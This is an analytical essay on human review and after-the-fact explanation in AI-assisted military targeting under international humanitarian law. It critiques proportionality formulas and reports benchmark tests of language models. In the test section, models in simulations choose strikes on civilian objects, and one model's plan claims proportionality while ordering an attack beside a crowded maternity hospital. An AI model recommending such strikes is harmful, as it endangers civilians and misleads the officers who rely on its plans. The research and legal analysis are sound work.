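# Human Review Before an Attack and Explanation Afterwards in AI-Assisted Military Targeting

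## The law of attack, the targeting cycle and decision-support systems

AI-assisted military targeting is the use of software, much of which now learns from data, to help armed forces choose targets and weapons and estimate the likely harm to civilians. A human still makes the decision, at least formally. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight, places duties on that human and on the state or armed group they fight for, but not on software, which cannot stand trial.

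Armed forces can try to keep humans responsible in practice in two ways. In an ex ante review, a human examines the decision-support system's output before the attack. In an ex post explanation, someone explains after the attack how and why the commander judged it lawful. Both depend on the rules an attack must satisfy and the staff routine officers use to apply them.

### The rules on attack

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so a defender's artillery fire is subject to the same rules as an invader's air strike.

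The most basic rule is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge that carries enemy tanks may therefore stop being a military objective once the front has moved on. Article 50(1) requires a person of doubtful status to be treated as a civilian, and under Article 52(3) an attacker who is unsure whether a house or a school is in military use must presume that it is not.

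Even when the target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack whose expected incidental harm, meaning death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol classes such an attack as indiscriminate, and Article 57(2)(a)(iii) obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to refrain from launching it. The Article 57 rule matters more for software because it covers the staff officers who work with the system as well as the commander who approves the attack.

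The treaty does not define "excessive". Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* records the debates of about twenty military, academic and government experts whom the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Université Laval brought together in Quebec in 2016. One expert recalled that the lawyer Frits Kalshoven had suggested the word at the drafting conference, when states wanted an alternative to "proportionate", and that the delegates kept it without much discussion. Military manuals help mostly with extreme cases. A Belgian course manual lists the bombing of a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city as an example of a disproportionate attack. Canada's manual allows an air strike on an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing beside it. Israel's High Court of Justice came somewhat closer to the hard cases in 2006.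 It said that soldiers may shoot at a sniper on his porch even if they hit a civilian, but may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents and passers-by. Many real targeting decisions fall between those two examples.

According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the military advantage weighed against civilian harm has to be substantial and fairly close in time, and it has to come from the particular attack. Winning the war does not count, because it would outweigh any number of civilian casualties and the rule would then never prohibit an attack.

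Article 57 adds duties of care. It opens with one that is wider than attacks: in all military operations the parties must take constant care to spare civilians. CCDCOE, in *Principle of precautions*, treats this as a continuing obligation of conduct, under which more risk to civilians calls for more care. (CCDCOE is a cyber defence research centre with NATO accreditation.) The article then turns to attacks and to feasible precautions, the practicable steps that an attacker must take:

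- Planners and commanders must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- They must choose weapons and methods that avoid incidental harm, or at least minimise it.
- Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.
- They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.
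- They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Precautions and proportionality are separate requirements, though people often merge them. In their foreword to the Quebec report, Knut Dörmann of the ICRC and Julia Grignon of Université Laval wrote that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and also did not expect excessive harm. Suppose that planners expect a strike on a headquarters to kill three civilians. Even if three deaths would not be excessive, the strike is unlawful if a smaller bomb was available that would have achieved the same result without killing any civilians.

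### States outside the Protocol

Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 states parties to the Protocol as of June 2025. The United States and Israel, whose targeting software has drawn much of the public attention, are not among them. The United States signed in December 1977 but never ratified, and Israel never signed.

Most of the rules in Additional Protocol I also bind states that have not ratified it, because they are part of customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow in practice out of a sense of legal obligation. Human Rights First's *Weak Spots for Human Rights Protections in Defense Department Law of War* describes custom as "no less binding" than a treaty. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who surveyed state practice for the ICRC, found that the proportionality rule is custom in both wars between states and civil wars, in nearly the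 same words as the Protocol. In its *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that Articles 57 and 58, on precautions, now appeared to be custom, partly because no state seemed to contest them, including those that had not ratified the Protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Applicable Legal Standards* concludes that the ban on indiscriminate attacks binds Israel as custom. Israel's own 2006 military manual applies proportionality and calls it "a question of degree".

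Which of the Protocol's provisions count as custom is less settled, at least for the United States. No single official document lists the ones Washington accepts, according to *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a 2011 review of American sources. The nearest thing is the Law of War Manual, which the Department of Defense describes as authoritative legal guidance for its personnel in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. The manual's 2016 revision separated the precautions that the law requires from further ones that US forces take by choice, as Just Security noted in *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016). The original 2015 edition denied that the Protocol's doubt rules reflect custom. The department amended that passage in 2023, a change the Lieber Institute examined in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*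 (2023). The disagreement matters when software scores a person as a probable fighter. How much checking the score needs depends partly on whether the remaining doubt carries a legal presumption of civilian status or is merely one fact among others.

### The reasonable commander

Two competent officers can weigh the same attack and disagree, so the law needs a standard for their judgement. The usual wording comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the trial judgment of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) against the general who led the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. The judges asked whether someone in the attacker's position, who was reasonably well informed and made sensible use of the facts at hand, "could have expected" the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties.

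The "commander" in the name of the standard comes from a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor and, in June 2000, proposed the "reasonable military commander" as the measure. The committee accepted that officers with different training, combat experience and national histories would differ in close cases, but expected many of them to agree when the harm was clearly disproportionate. The German scholar Michael Bothe found this unsatisfactory unless someone defined the commander in more civilian terms. The experts in Gisel's report split over whether the standard is subjective or objective, and heard that people with military expertise can react in radically different ways to similar scenarios. Such differences make a proportionality judgement hard to check, by eye or by formula. A reviewer can show that a decision falls outside the range of reasonable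 answers, but often cannot show that one answer inside the range was right.

The judges also measured the attack by what the attacker expected. According to ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the tribunal's own summary of the case, the rule "does not refer to the actual damage caused" because its key words are "expected" and "anticipated". Germany declared on ratifying the Protocol that a decision must be judged on the information available at the time, not in hindsight, and eleven other states made similar declarations. The reason is that commanders can obey a rule only when they act, before the result is known.

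Proportionality depends on the civilian harm expected before an attack, so a careful commander is protected if the attack goes wrong, while a careless one can still be held responsible if it turns out better than it might have. In one shelling of a crowd in Sarajevo, half of the victims were soldiers, but the Trial Chamber still found the attack disproportionate because whoever planned it must have expected excessive civilian harm.

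The standard also requires commanders to actively seek out relevant information that they can reasonably obtain, which no expert in Quebec disputed. When software recommends a target, its recommendation becomes part of the available information. It seems fair to infer that the images behind the recommendation and whatever the staff know about the system's errors do too.

### Decision-support systems

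A decision-support system is software that gives a human information or a recommendation for a decision that the human formally takes. Armed forces had such tools long before the current wave of AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A rule-based program like this gives the same output for the same input, and an officer could check it by hand. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, such as satellite images, intercepted communications, audio or biometric records, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output.

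Unlike decision-support systems, autonomous weapons, as the ICRC defines them, "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" after activation. The same image-recognition model could be part of either kind of system. With decision support, a person must approve the attack before force is used, whereas the last human decision with an autonomous weapon may come at activation, before anyone knows which particular target the weapon will strike. The legal duties on the humans are the same in both cases, but only decision support gives a reviewer a specific recommendation to examine before each attack.

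That difference shrinks if the person approves everything. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against reading too much into the word "support", since a system can also weaken the human role it is supposed to serve.

### One strike through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the military procedure that runs from setting objectives to assessing an attack's effects. United States joint doctrine divides it into six steps, and NATO's version is similar. Staffs constantly return to earlier steps, and they compress the whole sequence when a target appears at short notice. The following example describes a fictional strike by an army whose supply road has come under rocket fire.

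**1. Objectives.** The commander wants the rocket fire to stop within a week. Nobody has named a target yet, so the proportionality rule cannot be applied, but the duty of constant care already covers the planning. The staff will later describe the military advantage of each strike by reference to this objective. Decision-support systems can simulate and compare possible courses of action.

**2. Target development.** The staff look for things whose loss would stop the rockets. Their software searches satellite images and radio intercepts and nominates a warehouse on the edge of a town, because lorries keep arriving there at night. Distinction and the duty to verify apply at this step. A warehouse normally serves civilian purposes, so if doubt remains, the staff must presume under the Protocol that it is not in military use. An analyst who opens the images behind the nomination and requests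 new ones is already carrying out ex ante review. She finds launch tubes on the loading dock. She also checks a second depot in an empty quarry. The army would have to attack that depot instead if its loss brought a similar advantage, but it holds only a few rockets.

**3. Capabilities analysis.** Planners now match weapons to the target, and the rule on means and methods governs their choice. They use software to produce the collateral damage estimate, a calculation of the civilian harm the attack is likely to cause. A large bomb by day would kill about fourteen people, most of them in the workshop next door. A smaller bomb at two in the morning, when the workshop is empty, would kill two people, a caretaker and his wife. If the smaller bomb will destroy the rockets and a night strike is practicable, the planners must prefer that option. Some researchers also want software to model the next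 question, whether two deaths would be excessive.

**4. The commander's decision.** The commander judges whether the attack is proportionate by comparing two expected deaths with the end of most of the rocket fire, and approves the strike. The duty to refrain from a disproportionate attack applies fully at this step, which is also the most visible form of ex ante review. The commander can ask how old the pictures are and why the estimate treats the workshop as empty. Software may have proposed the aircraft and the time. It may also have presented the case as a single page with a green border, and the commander would then have to work out unprompted what to ask.

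**5. Planning and execution of the mission.** Circumstances can change between approval and impact, so Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if the facts turn out to be different. This duty extends to the crew, who must hold fire or report back if they see people at the workshop. But Gisel's experts noted that many pilots no longer see what they hit, because their bombs fly to coordinates entered beforehand. In this example, the crew sees nothing unusual and releases the bomb. Software at this step might track vehicles, update the route or raise an alert when new data contradict the old.

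**6. Assessment.** Images from the next morning show a destroyed warehouse and a collapsed workshop. Eleven civilians are dead. Families who had fled fighting elsewhere had moved into the workshop two days before the strike. Staff again use software as they compare the effects with the estimate and decide whether to strike again. Precautions can no longer help these eleven people, but staff must take their deaths into account when they estimate the effects of the next attack.

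The explanation begins at this step, although most of its material dates from steps two to five. Eleven deaths when the estimate was two do not prove a violation. If the last picture of the workshop was four days old and a drone was free to fly over it that evening, the fault probably lies in the precautions, and arguing over whether two deaths were excessive will not reveal it. If no drone was free and no report of the families had reached the staff, the same strike with the same deaths may have been lawful.

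To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the decision record, which consists of the data, software version, outputs, human actions and times that the army stored when it took the decision. The record must also cover the military advantage the army anticipated. In *Prlić*, a case about the siege of East Mostar, the Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges called the harm from artillery attacks excessive without determining what advantage the attackers anticipated. The Appeals Chamber held in 2017 that this was an error of law, though it upheld the finding of unlawful attacks on civilians on other grounds.

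Accountability means answering for a decision and facing consequences for it. In the warehouse case, the commander has to give reasons to someone with the power to test them. If the reasons are inadequate, there must be consequences, such as retraining, loss of command, a criminal trial or reparation by the state. The analyst may also have to answer for the choices they made, as may the people who bought the software and decided how fresh its data had to be. Several of the Quebec experts said that an army does not reduce its own responsibility by putting an officer in a job beyond his training.

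Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to examine a commander's reasons, because armies often rely on classified intelligence and may not want to disclose the advantage they sought. Gisel reports a proposal by Marco Sassòli and Lindsey Cameron that parties keep records of their decisions and release them after a certain time, so that outsiders could examine them. Until then, the only people able to test the commander's reasons may be colleagues in the same army.

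## How software represents a proportionality judgement

In the warehouse strike, the commander had a number for the expected harm (two deaths) but only a verbal description of the advantage (an end to most of the rocket fire), so weighing them was a matter of judgement. Armed forces have used software to estimate harm since at least the early 2000s. A few researchers have since tried to express the advantage as a number too, so that software can compare the two.

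### Damage estimates and casualty cut-offs

Planners begin a collateral damage estimate with a target, a weapon and a time of day. They work out how far the blast and fragments will reach, which buildings lie within that distance and how many civilians are likely to be inside them. US programs for this include the Collateral Damage Estimation Tool, nicknamed "Bugsplat", which works from imagery and other data, and the Population Density Reference Table, which projects how many civilians are likely to be in an area. Such a table describes what is usual for a place, so it cannot show, for example, that displaced families moved into a particular workshop two days ago.

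*Proportionality under Pressure*, a 2025 paper by the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, notes that these models often omit secondary explosions and the harm that spreads after a strike, for instance when a town loses its power. The warehouse was full of rockets, so secondary explosions are the obvious worry there. An estimate that covered only the small bomb might treat the workshop next door as safe, even though the rockets could bring it down.

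Some forces then compare the estimate with a fixed limit. The United States used the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needed approval from higher up. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) gives two figures that the legal scholar Gregory McNeal pieced together from leaked documents and testimony. In Iraq in 2003, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, the cut-off for urban strikes was reportedly 35. In other operations it was zero.

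A cut-off determines who must approve an attack, but it can't determine whether the attack is lawful because it doesn't account for the military advantage. A strike expected to kill 29 civilians to destroy one lorry would have fallen below the Iraq figure of 30, but almost any commander would call it disproportionate. A strike expected to kill 31 might be lawful if it stopped an assault on a city. Geoffrey Corn, an American law-of-war scholar, says the cut-off was meant to make commanders refer decisions to their superiors, not to define the legal limit. Dorsey accepts that this was the intention but thinks the number still affects people's judgement, since officers who work under a limit of 30 may come to see 30 deaths as acceptable. She says the Pentagon had dropped the cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018.

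### A model with two values and three tests

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) describes a hypothetical targeting system that carries out the legal tests itself. The paper models a fully autonomous weapon in order to cover every test, but it gives each test its own module, so a decision-support system could use the proportionality module alone and leave the rest to people. The steps below come mainly from *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), which works out the mathematics more fully.

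The software starts with a list of possible "decisions", each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and means of delivery. For every decision, it predicts the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It then scores the outcomes against "values", which are general goods that an outcome can satisfy to varying degrees. The civilian value covers people's lives, health, well-being, possessions and infrastructure, and its score falls as incidental harm rises. The other main value is military advantage.

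Expected harm and expected military advantage are too broad to score directly, so the model calculates each from narrower sub-values. Military advantage, for example, includes ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activity. The method for combining the sub-values comes from *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), a working paper that Zurek and van Engers wrote with Taylor Woodcock and Magdalena Pacholska. The model in that paper was already intended for decision support, weighing expected harm against expected advantage for a human user.

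Programmers can write a formula that calculates the scores from the weapon's characteristics and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings. Alternatively, people can score a large set of sample outcomes, and a machine-learning program can learn to predict the score they would give a new outcome.

Because nobody knows which outcome will happen, the model uses an expected level of satisfaction. It multiplies the score of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose, in the warehouse case, that the software had put the chance of families sheltering in the workshop at one in ten. The expected number of deaths would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 11, or 2.9. A commander who saw only 2.9 would miss the most useful fact, that one more drone flight could rule out the disaster.

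The model also ignores outcomes whose probability is below a threshold, *t*, which represents a reasonable chance of occurring. If *t* is 0.15, it ignores the outcome with a one-in-ten chance. The published formula does not rescale the remaining probabilities, so the expected harm would be 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 deaths, which is fewer than the two deaths in the best case.

Three tests then apply the law to the scores. In the 2022 version they use IH for incidental harm and MA for military advantage:

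- **Choice of target**, from Article 57(3): if two targets offer a similar advantage, select the one that involves less harm.
- **Proportionality**: an attack is legal if IH ÷ MA is no greater than a threshold, *p*.
- **Minimisation**: select the option with the lowest IH ÷ MA.

Both versions also filter out any option that breaks a weapons treaty or misses the minimum scores the commander enters as goals. The software ranks the remaining options by military advantage, on the assumption that commanders prefer the most useful lawful attack.

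Zurek and colleagues want explicit, hand-written rules for the legal tests, and accept machine learning for the steps that come before them. They want rules because the assessment stage of the targeting cycle requires someone to justify the decision, and a rule-based program can show which tests an option passed or failed. They accept machine learning for the earlier steps because battlefields are too varied for hand-written rules, and because the law sets no rigid method for estimating harm or advantage. The two parts also need different checks. Engineers can measure how accurate the predictions are, and lawyers and logicians can examine the rules line by line.

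Most of the difficult judgement happens before the rules apply. Dividing 6 by 40 and comparing the result with *p* is easy to follow, but the decision that an attack is worth 40 is contested. If a trained program produced the 40, the explanation amounts to the attack's resemblance to examples that other people labelled. A report in the ICRC library warns that decision support based on machine learning is harder for users to predict, understand and explain. Zurek and colleagues call the scoring the key technical and moral challenge of their approach, and probably its most controversial element.

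### Two options and a threshold

A small example shows what the tests do. Suppose that a commander has two options, with harm and advantage in abstract units.

| Option | Harm | Advantage | Harm ÷ advantage | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | legal | illegal |
| B | 6 | 40 | 0.15 | legal | legal |

With *p* at 0.25, both options pass the proportionality test. The minimisation test then selects B because its ratio is lower, although B does three times as much harm as A. With *p* at 0.18, only B is lawful.

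The Protocol gives some support to the result at 0.18 because it prohibits harm that is excessive "in relation to" the advantage. A little harm can therefore be excessive if the advantage is trivial, and more harm can be acceptable if the advantage is large. It would be strange to say that killing two civilians is more lawful than killing six, whatever each attack achieves.

B is much harder to defend as the option that minimises harm. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to choose means and methods "with a view to avoiding, and in any event to minimizing" incidental loss. They must minimise the loss itself, not the loss per unit of advantage. Kwik and colleagues point out that the duty covers only feasible precautions, and that commanders may reject a precaution that would reduce their advantage too much. That is a good reason to allow B when A would not achieve what the commander needs,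 but the formula selects B even when A would.

A rule closer to the text would set the advantage the mission requires, discard the options that fall short, and choose the least harmful of the rest. If the mission needs 8 units, the answer is A. If it needs 15, the answer is B. The commander's minimum scores in the 2023 model could set this requirement, but the model applies them as a separate filter, which can leave no options even when a suitable one exists. If the commander's minimum is 10 and there is a third option, C, with a harm of 1 and an advantage of 8, C has the best ratio, 0.125, so A and B fail the minimisation test. C then fails the commander's minimum, and no option remains. Zurek and colleagues treat an empty list as proof that no attack could satisfy both the goals and the law, but A would reach the goal with only 2 units of harm. This mistake at least errs towards not attacking,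 but a commander who saw it happen a few times would probably stop trusting the software or switch off the test.

The formula for choosing between targets has a simpler flaw. The 2022 version selects X if X and Y offer a similar advantage and X does less harm, and otherwise selects Y. The advantages of A and B, 10 and 40, are not similar, so the formula selects whichever option is labelled Y, and swapping the labels changes the answer. Article 57(3) gives no rule for choosing between targets whose advantages are not similar.

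The 2023 version removes the default. It rejects an option only if another offers the same advantage with less harm. But the two advantages must now be exactly equal, whereas the treaty says "similar". The test would not compare two attacks with advantages of 10 and 10.1, and since scores on a continuous scale hardly ever match exactly, it would rarely reject an option.

The proportionality formula in the 2023 article also appears to be the wrong way round. An attack passes if its advantage is less than or equal to *p* times the civilian score, which is higher when civilians fare better. If the civilian score is 5 and *p* is 2, the limit is 10, so an attack with an advantage of 8 passes, while one with an advantage of 12 and the same effects on civilians fails. The article's prose describes the rule correctly, so this is presumably a slip in the notation, but it would matter a great deal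 if a contractor copied the formula into software.

### Who sets the threshold

Neither article says who should choose *p*. The treaty gives no value for it, and a value would mean nothing without the scales used for the scores. If the designers doubled every advantage score, they would have to halve *p* to get the same verdicts. Whoever sets *p* therefore has to know exactly how the scores work, and anyone who changes the scores also changes the legal threshold, perhaps without noticing.

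A defence ministry could fix one value for all its forces, but commanders would then apply a balance that officials had struck without seeing the target, perhaps years earlier. One value is also unlikely to suit every attack. Chatham House (2018) calls balancing the two sides "extremely complex as a matter of law and practice" and stresses how much attacks differ, from deliberate, carefully planned strikes to decisions in the heat of battle.

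The commander could instead set *p* for each attack. That would keep the decision with the person accountable for it, but a commander who prefers option A and finds that it fails at 0.18 can enter 0.25. The software would then add little beyond a record of the number the commander chose. That record might still be useful, because an investigator could ask why the threshold changed.

The people who label the training examples also influence the program's judgement, though their influence is hidden. Officers can disagree sharply about the same scenario, so a program trained on their labels would normally give an answer somewhere between theirs, which might match none of their views. The reasonable commander standard instead accepts a range of answers. A fixed *p* replaces that range with a single cutoff, so that an attack at 0.179 is legal and one at 0.181 is a violation.

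Zurek and colleagues recognise that the law allows a range of reasonable judgements. They imagine the enemy's high command meeting either in a museum full of art or in a hotel with civilians inside, and accept that equally reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to strike. They also do not expect commanders to be able to say how much weight they gave to each additional officer killed or waiter injured. In their view, a commander need only state the expected advantage and harm and give a judgement that is not unreasonable. This is a sensible reading of the law, and it suggests that the single threshold is a requirement of the software more than of the law.

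### Models that learn the assessment

Other researchers, most actively Clara Maathuis of the Open University of the Netherlands, have modelled the assessment with different techniques. In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis used a program that tries out actions in simulated situations, receives a reward or penalty for each, and gradually learns which action earns the most reward in each situation. She built two versions, one that counts only physical collateral damage and one that also counts psychological harm to civilians.

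The versions differ on a legal question. The Protocol refers to "injury to civilians" without specifying whether that includes mental injury. Dorsey argues that it does, and that commanders should also consider displacement and lost livelihoods. A developer who chooses one version takes a side in that debate, and the officer who uses the program may never learn that the debate exists.

Maathuis and Scharringa (2025) combined a neural network with fuzzy logic, which allows a statement such as "the expected harm is high" to be partly true. *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* uses a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links military, technical, social and ethical factors by probabilities, so that new information about one changes the estimates for the others. Maathuis has also worked on agent-based and genetic versions.

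The researchers test these models on scenarios they construct themselves. Such tests can show that a program behaves as its designer intended, but not whether the designer's idea of proportionality matches the law. A Q-learning program, for instance, learns from rewards that the designer wrote, so a high success rate means that it has learned the designer's idea. The formulas in the previous example contain a visible *p* that people can dispute. In a program that learns from rewards, the equivalent choice is spread across the whole reward scheme, and a military lawyer would need help to find it.

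### Testing language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have no explicit threshold. They write a recommendation in ordinary prose, and researchers have begun to test how often following it would break the law.

Drinkall had three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1) play nations in a simulated crisis lasting several turns, and ran 90 simulations across three regions of the world. He counted how often each model chose to strike civilian objects and how often it chose "dual-use" ones, such as power stations, that serve both civilians and armed forces. He also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a simulated casualty value, named after the American cut-offs, to represent the civilian deaths it implied.

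All three models struck civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, with a mean casualty value of 28.4. Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90, with a mean of 17.6. The models' mean casualty value also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The strikes on civilian objects are the more telling result, because no military advantage makes them lawful. The casualty values are less informative about proportionality. They leave out military advantage, and Drinkall acknowledges that they measure tolerance of harm rather than lawfulness. They also cover only strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, so if a model bombed a barracks and killed the families next door, the classic case for the proportionality rule, those deaths would not appear in the average. Drinkall used ordinary commercial models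 and does not claim that his results predict the behaviour of versions adapted for military use.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark and closer to the legal rules. It contains 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names and places removed. Nine models each had to write a plan of action. Three experts in military law broke the legal principles down into checklists. Three language models then marked every plan against the checklists, and a majority vote decided whether it complied.

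| Group of models | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Large commercial (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 85.0–92.0% |
| Large open (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Llama-4-Maverick) | 75.6–82.2% |
| Small enough for a laptop (Qwen3.5-4B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama-3.2-3B) | 31.0–38.5% |

The compliance score is the percentage of opportunities to break the law in which the model's plan stayed legal. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed on 8% of them. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, accounting for 38% of the total. Compressing the small models to make them faster greatly lowered their scores, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 31.0% to 7.5%. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised scores by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the five models that could do so.

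Li and colleagues also tested models with parts of each scenario hidden, and beyond a certain point the plans broke down. When the details of terrain and nearby civilians were missing but the troop numbers remained, models often only compared troop numbers. They seldom asked for more information or became more cautious.

There are reasons to treat the scores with care. The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the models under test, so each helped to score its own answers. In a comparison on 27 scenarios, candidate judges agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average when they had the checklists, but 71.1% of the time when they relied on their own view of the law. Most of the legal judgement is therefore in the checklists, and a model's score shows how well it agrees with the three people who wrote them. The paper dates all its testing to January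 and February 2026, although OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, and does not explain the discrepancy.

A plan can cite proportionality and still violate it, as one published answer from DeepSeek-V3.2 shows. In the scenario, rebels hold a six-storey building that shares a courtyard with a maternity hospital, where more than 800 people are sheltering. The model's plan forbade tanks to fire high explosive at the building on grounds of proportionality, but then ordered snipers to shoot at the fuel cans on the rebels' vehicles. The plan's paragraph on humanitarian law would have reassured a busy officer. But Li and colleagues went through the plan by hand and noticed that the vehicles were in the shared courtyard, where the explosion would probably have caused the mass casualties that the plan was supposed to avoid.

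The benchmark's 136 scenarios were also never given to serving officers, so it is unknown whether 92% is better or worse than a competent staff would manage, or whether officers would do better with the model's advice than without it. For decision support, the last question is the important one. Li and colleagues conclude only that current models are not ready for unsupervised use, and describe their results as a snapshot of early 2026.

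### The case against numbers

Dorsey objects to calculating proportionality at all. She sees it as a qualitative judgement that a commander makes in good faith about one attack in its own circumstances, which fixed arithmetic cannot replace. She traces the belief that it can back to the Vietnam War, when the United States ran the Hamlet Evaluation System, which scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective and manipulated data made the scores unreliable. The habit of ignoring whatever is hard to measure is called the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, a US defence secretary during the war. The language models that defaulted to troop numbers made much the same mistake.

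Dorsey also worries that a precise figure looks objective and discourages questions, especially when officers are in a hurry and inclined to accept the machine's output. She thinks that a focus on proportionality distracts armies from the duties that come before it. Commanders should first take every feasible precaution, and should ask whether the harm is excessive only if some harm remains unavoidable. The minimisation formula supports her point, because it turns the duty to reduce harm into a second comparison of harm with advantage, and so can rate the attack that does three times the damage as the more careful choice.

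Software may be only partly responsible for the loss of the kind of judgement that Dorsey wants to protect. In *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll argue that legal writing had already expanded proportionality from a narrow rule into a general method of compromise, and that both this method and AI decision support build on cost-benefit analysis. If they are right, banning the software would not restore that judgement, because lawyers had begun to think in costs and benefits without it.

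Zurek and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They let commanders choose which tests to delegate, and insist that the commander remains legally responsible for all of them. In one arrangement they describe, a human stays in charge of scoring both harm and advantage. They also argue that explicit tests are transparent, because anyone can see why the system accepted or rejected an option.

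The argument from transparency is strong, and the errors in the formulas support it. A reader can check a formula by hand and find that an inequality points the wrong way, but nobody could find the same error by reading the millions of numbers inside a neural network. This transparency protects people only if someone checks the formulas, and it does not extend to the scores if a trained program supplies them.

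The claim that the human keeps the judgement is less convincing. If the commander supplies both scores, the software only divides one by the other, but if the software supplies them, it has already done the difficult part before the commander sees the result. According to the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Human Machine Interaction, Human Agency, and Proportionality* (2023), a later article by Woodcock, who co-wrote the 2022 working paper, considers whether working with such systems changes how commanders and their teams reason about the law, and whether it displaces their agency.

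The strongest argument for using numbers applies only to the expected harm. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, argues that military institutions have a moral obligation, whenever possible, to help commanders predict the good and the harm that an attack will do. Software that improved the estimate for the workshop would have served that purpose, and the army could have checked it afterwards, because a forecast of two deaths can be compared with eleven bodies. But the ruins of the warehouse would not show whether the attack was worth 40 units of advantage or 10. An army could therefore let software estimate the deaths and require the commander to state the expected advantage in words, which a legal adviser can question before the attack.

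## What a commander has to check before an attack

By the time a legal adviser questions the expected advantage, the staff have made most of the judgements on which an attack depends. Someone has accepted that the target is military, that the estimate of harm is sound and that a less harmful attack would not achieve the aim. In the warehouse case, this process began when software detected lorries arriving at night and nominated the warehouse as a target.

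### Verifying the target

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the duty to verify a target into stages. Legal qualification determines which kinds of people or objects an army may attack. Classification determines whether a particular person or object belongs to one of those kinds. Identification and location determine whether the person or object in the weapon's path is the one the staff classified.

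Much of the legal writing on these systems focuses on the human who approves the output. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage, because carelessness at one can undo the care taken at another. Staff might study a factory thoroughly and correctly conclude that it is a military objective. If the commander then orders the crew to bomb from a great height for their own safety, the crew may be unable to tell the factory from civilian ones nearby.

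Legal qualification goes wrong when an army defines a class of targets too broadly. The definition "buildings where the enemy stores rockets" is easy to defend under Article 52(2), but "buildings that the rocket unit's lorries visit" is not, because lorries also stop at bakeries and garages. Wolf sees few signs that armies want software to do legal qualification, so the lawyers' duties are the same as they were before AI. But the software may still search for a wider class of buildings than the lawyers approved, for example if engineers trained it on every building the unit had visited. The reviewer therefore needs the approved definition and a description of the training examples. As a precaution, a lawyer should compare the two before the search starts, and again whenever the military situation changes.

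Software is used mostly for classification. Wolf distinguishes the facts that make a target lawful from "proxy features", which only tend to accompany those facts. Rockets inside a warehouse make it a lawful target. Lorries at night are only a proxy, because a vegetable wholesaler has them too. A uniform is also a proxy, though usually a reliable one. When fighters wear no uniform, software can combine many weak proxies, such as frequent changes of phone, into a score.

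Someone then has to decide what score is high enough. In one of Wolf's examples, 99% of the people who show every feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every feature. If the enemy has 1,000 fighters, the software finds 500 of them and wrongly adds about five civilians. Suppose the army lowers the required score, so the software finds 900 fighters but only 80% of its nominations are right. The list grows to 1,125 people, of whom 225 are civilians.

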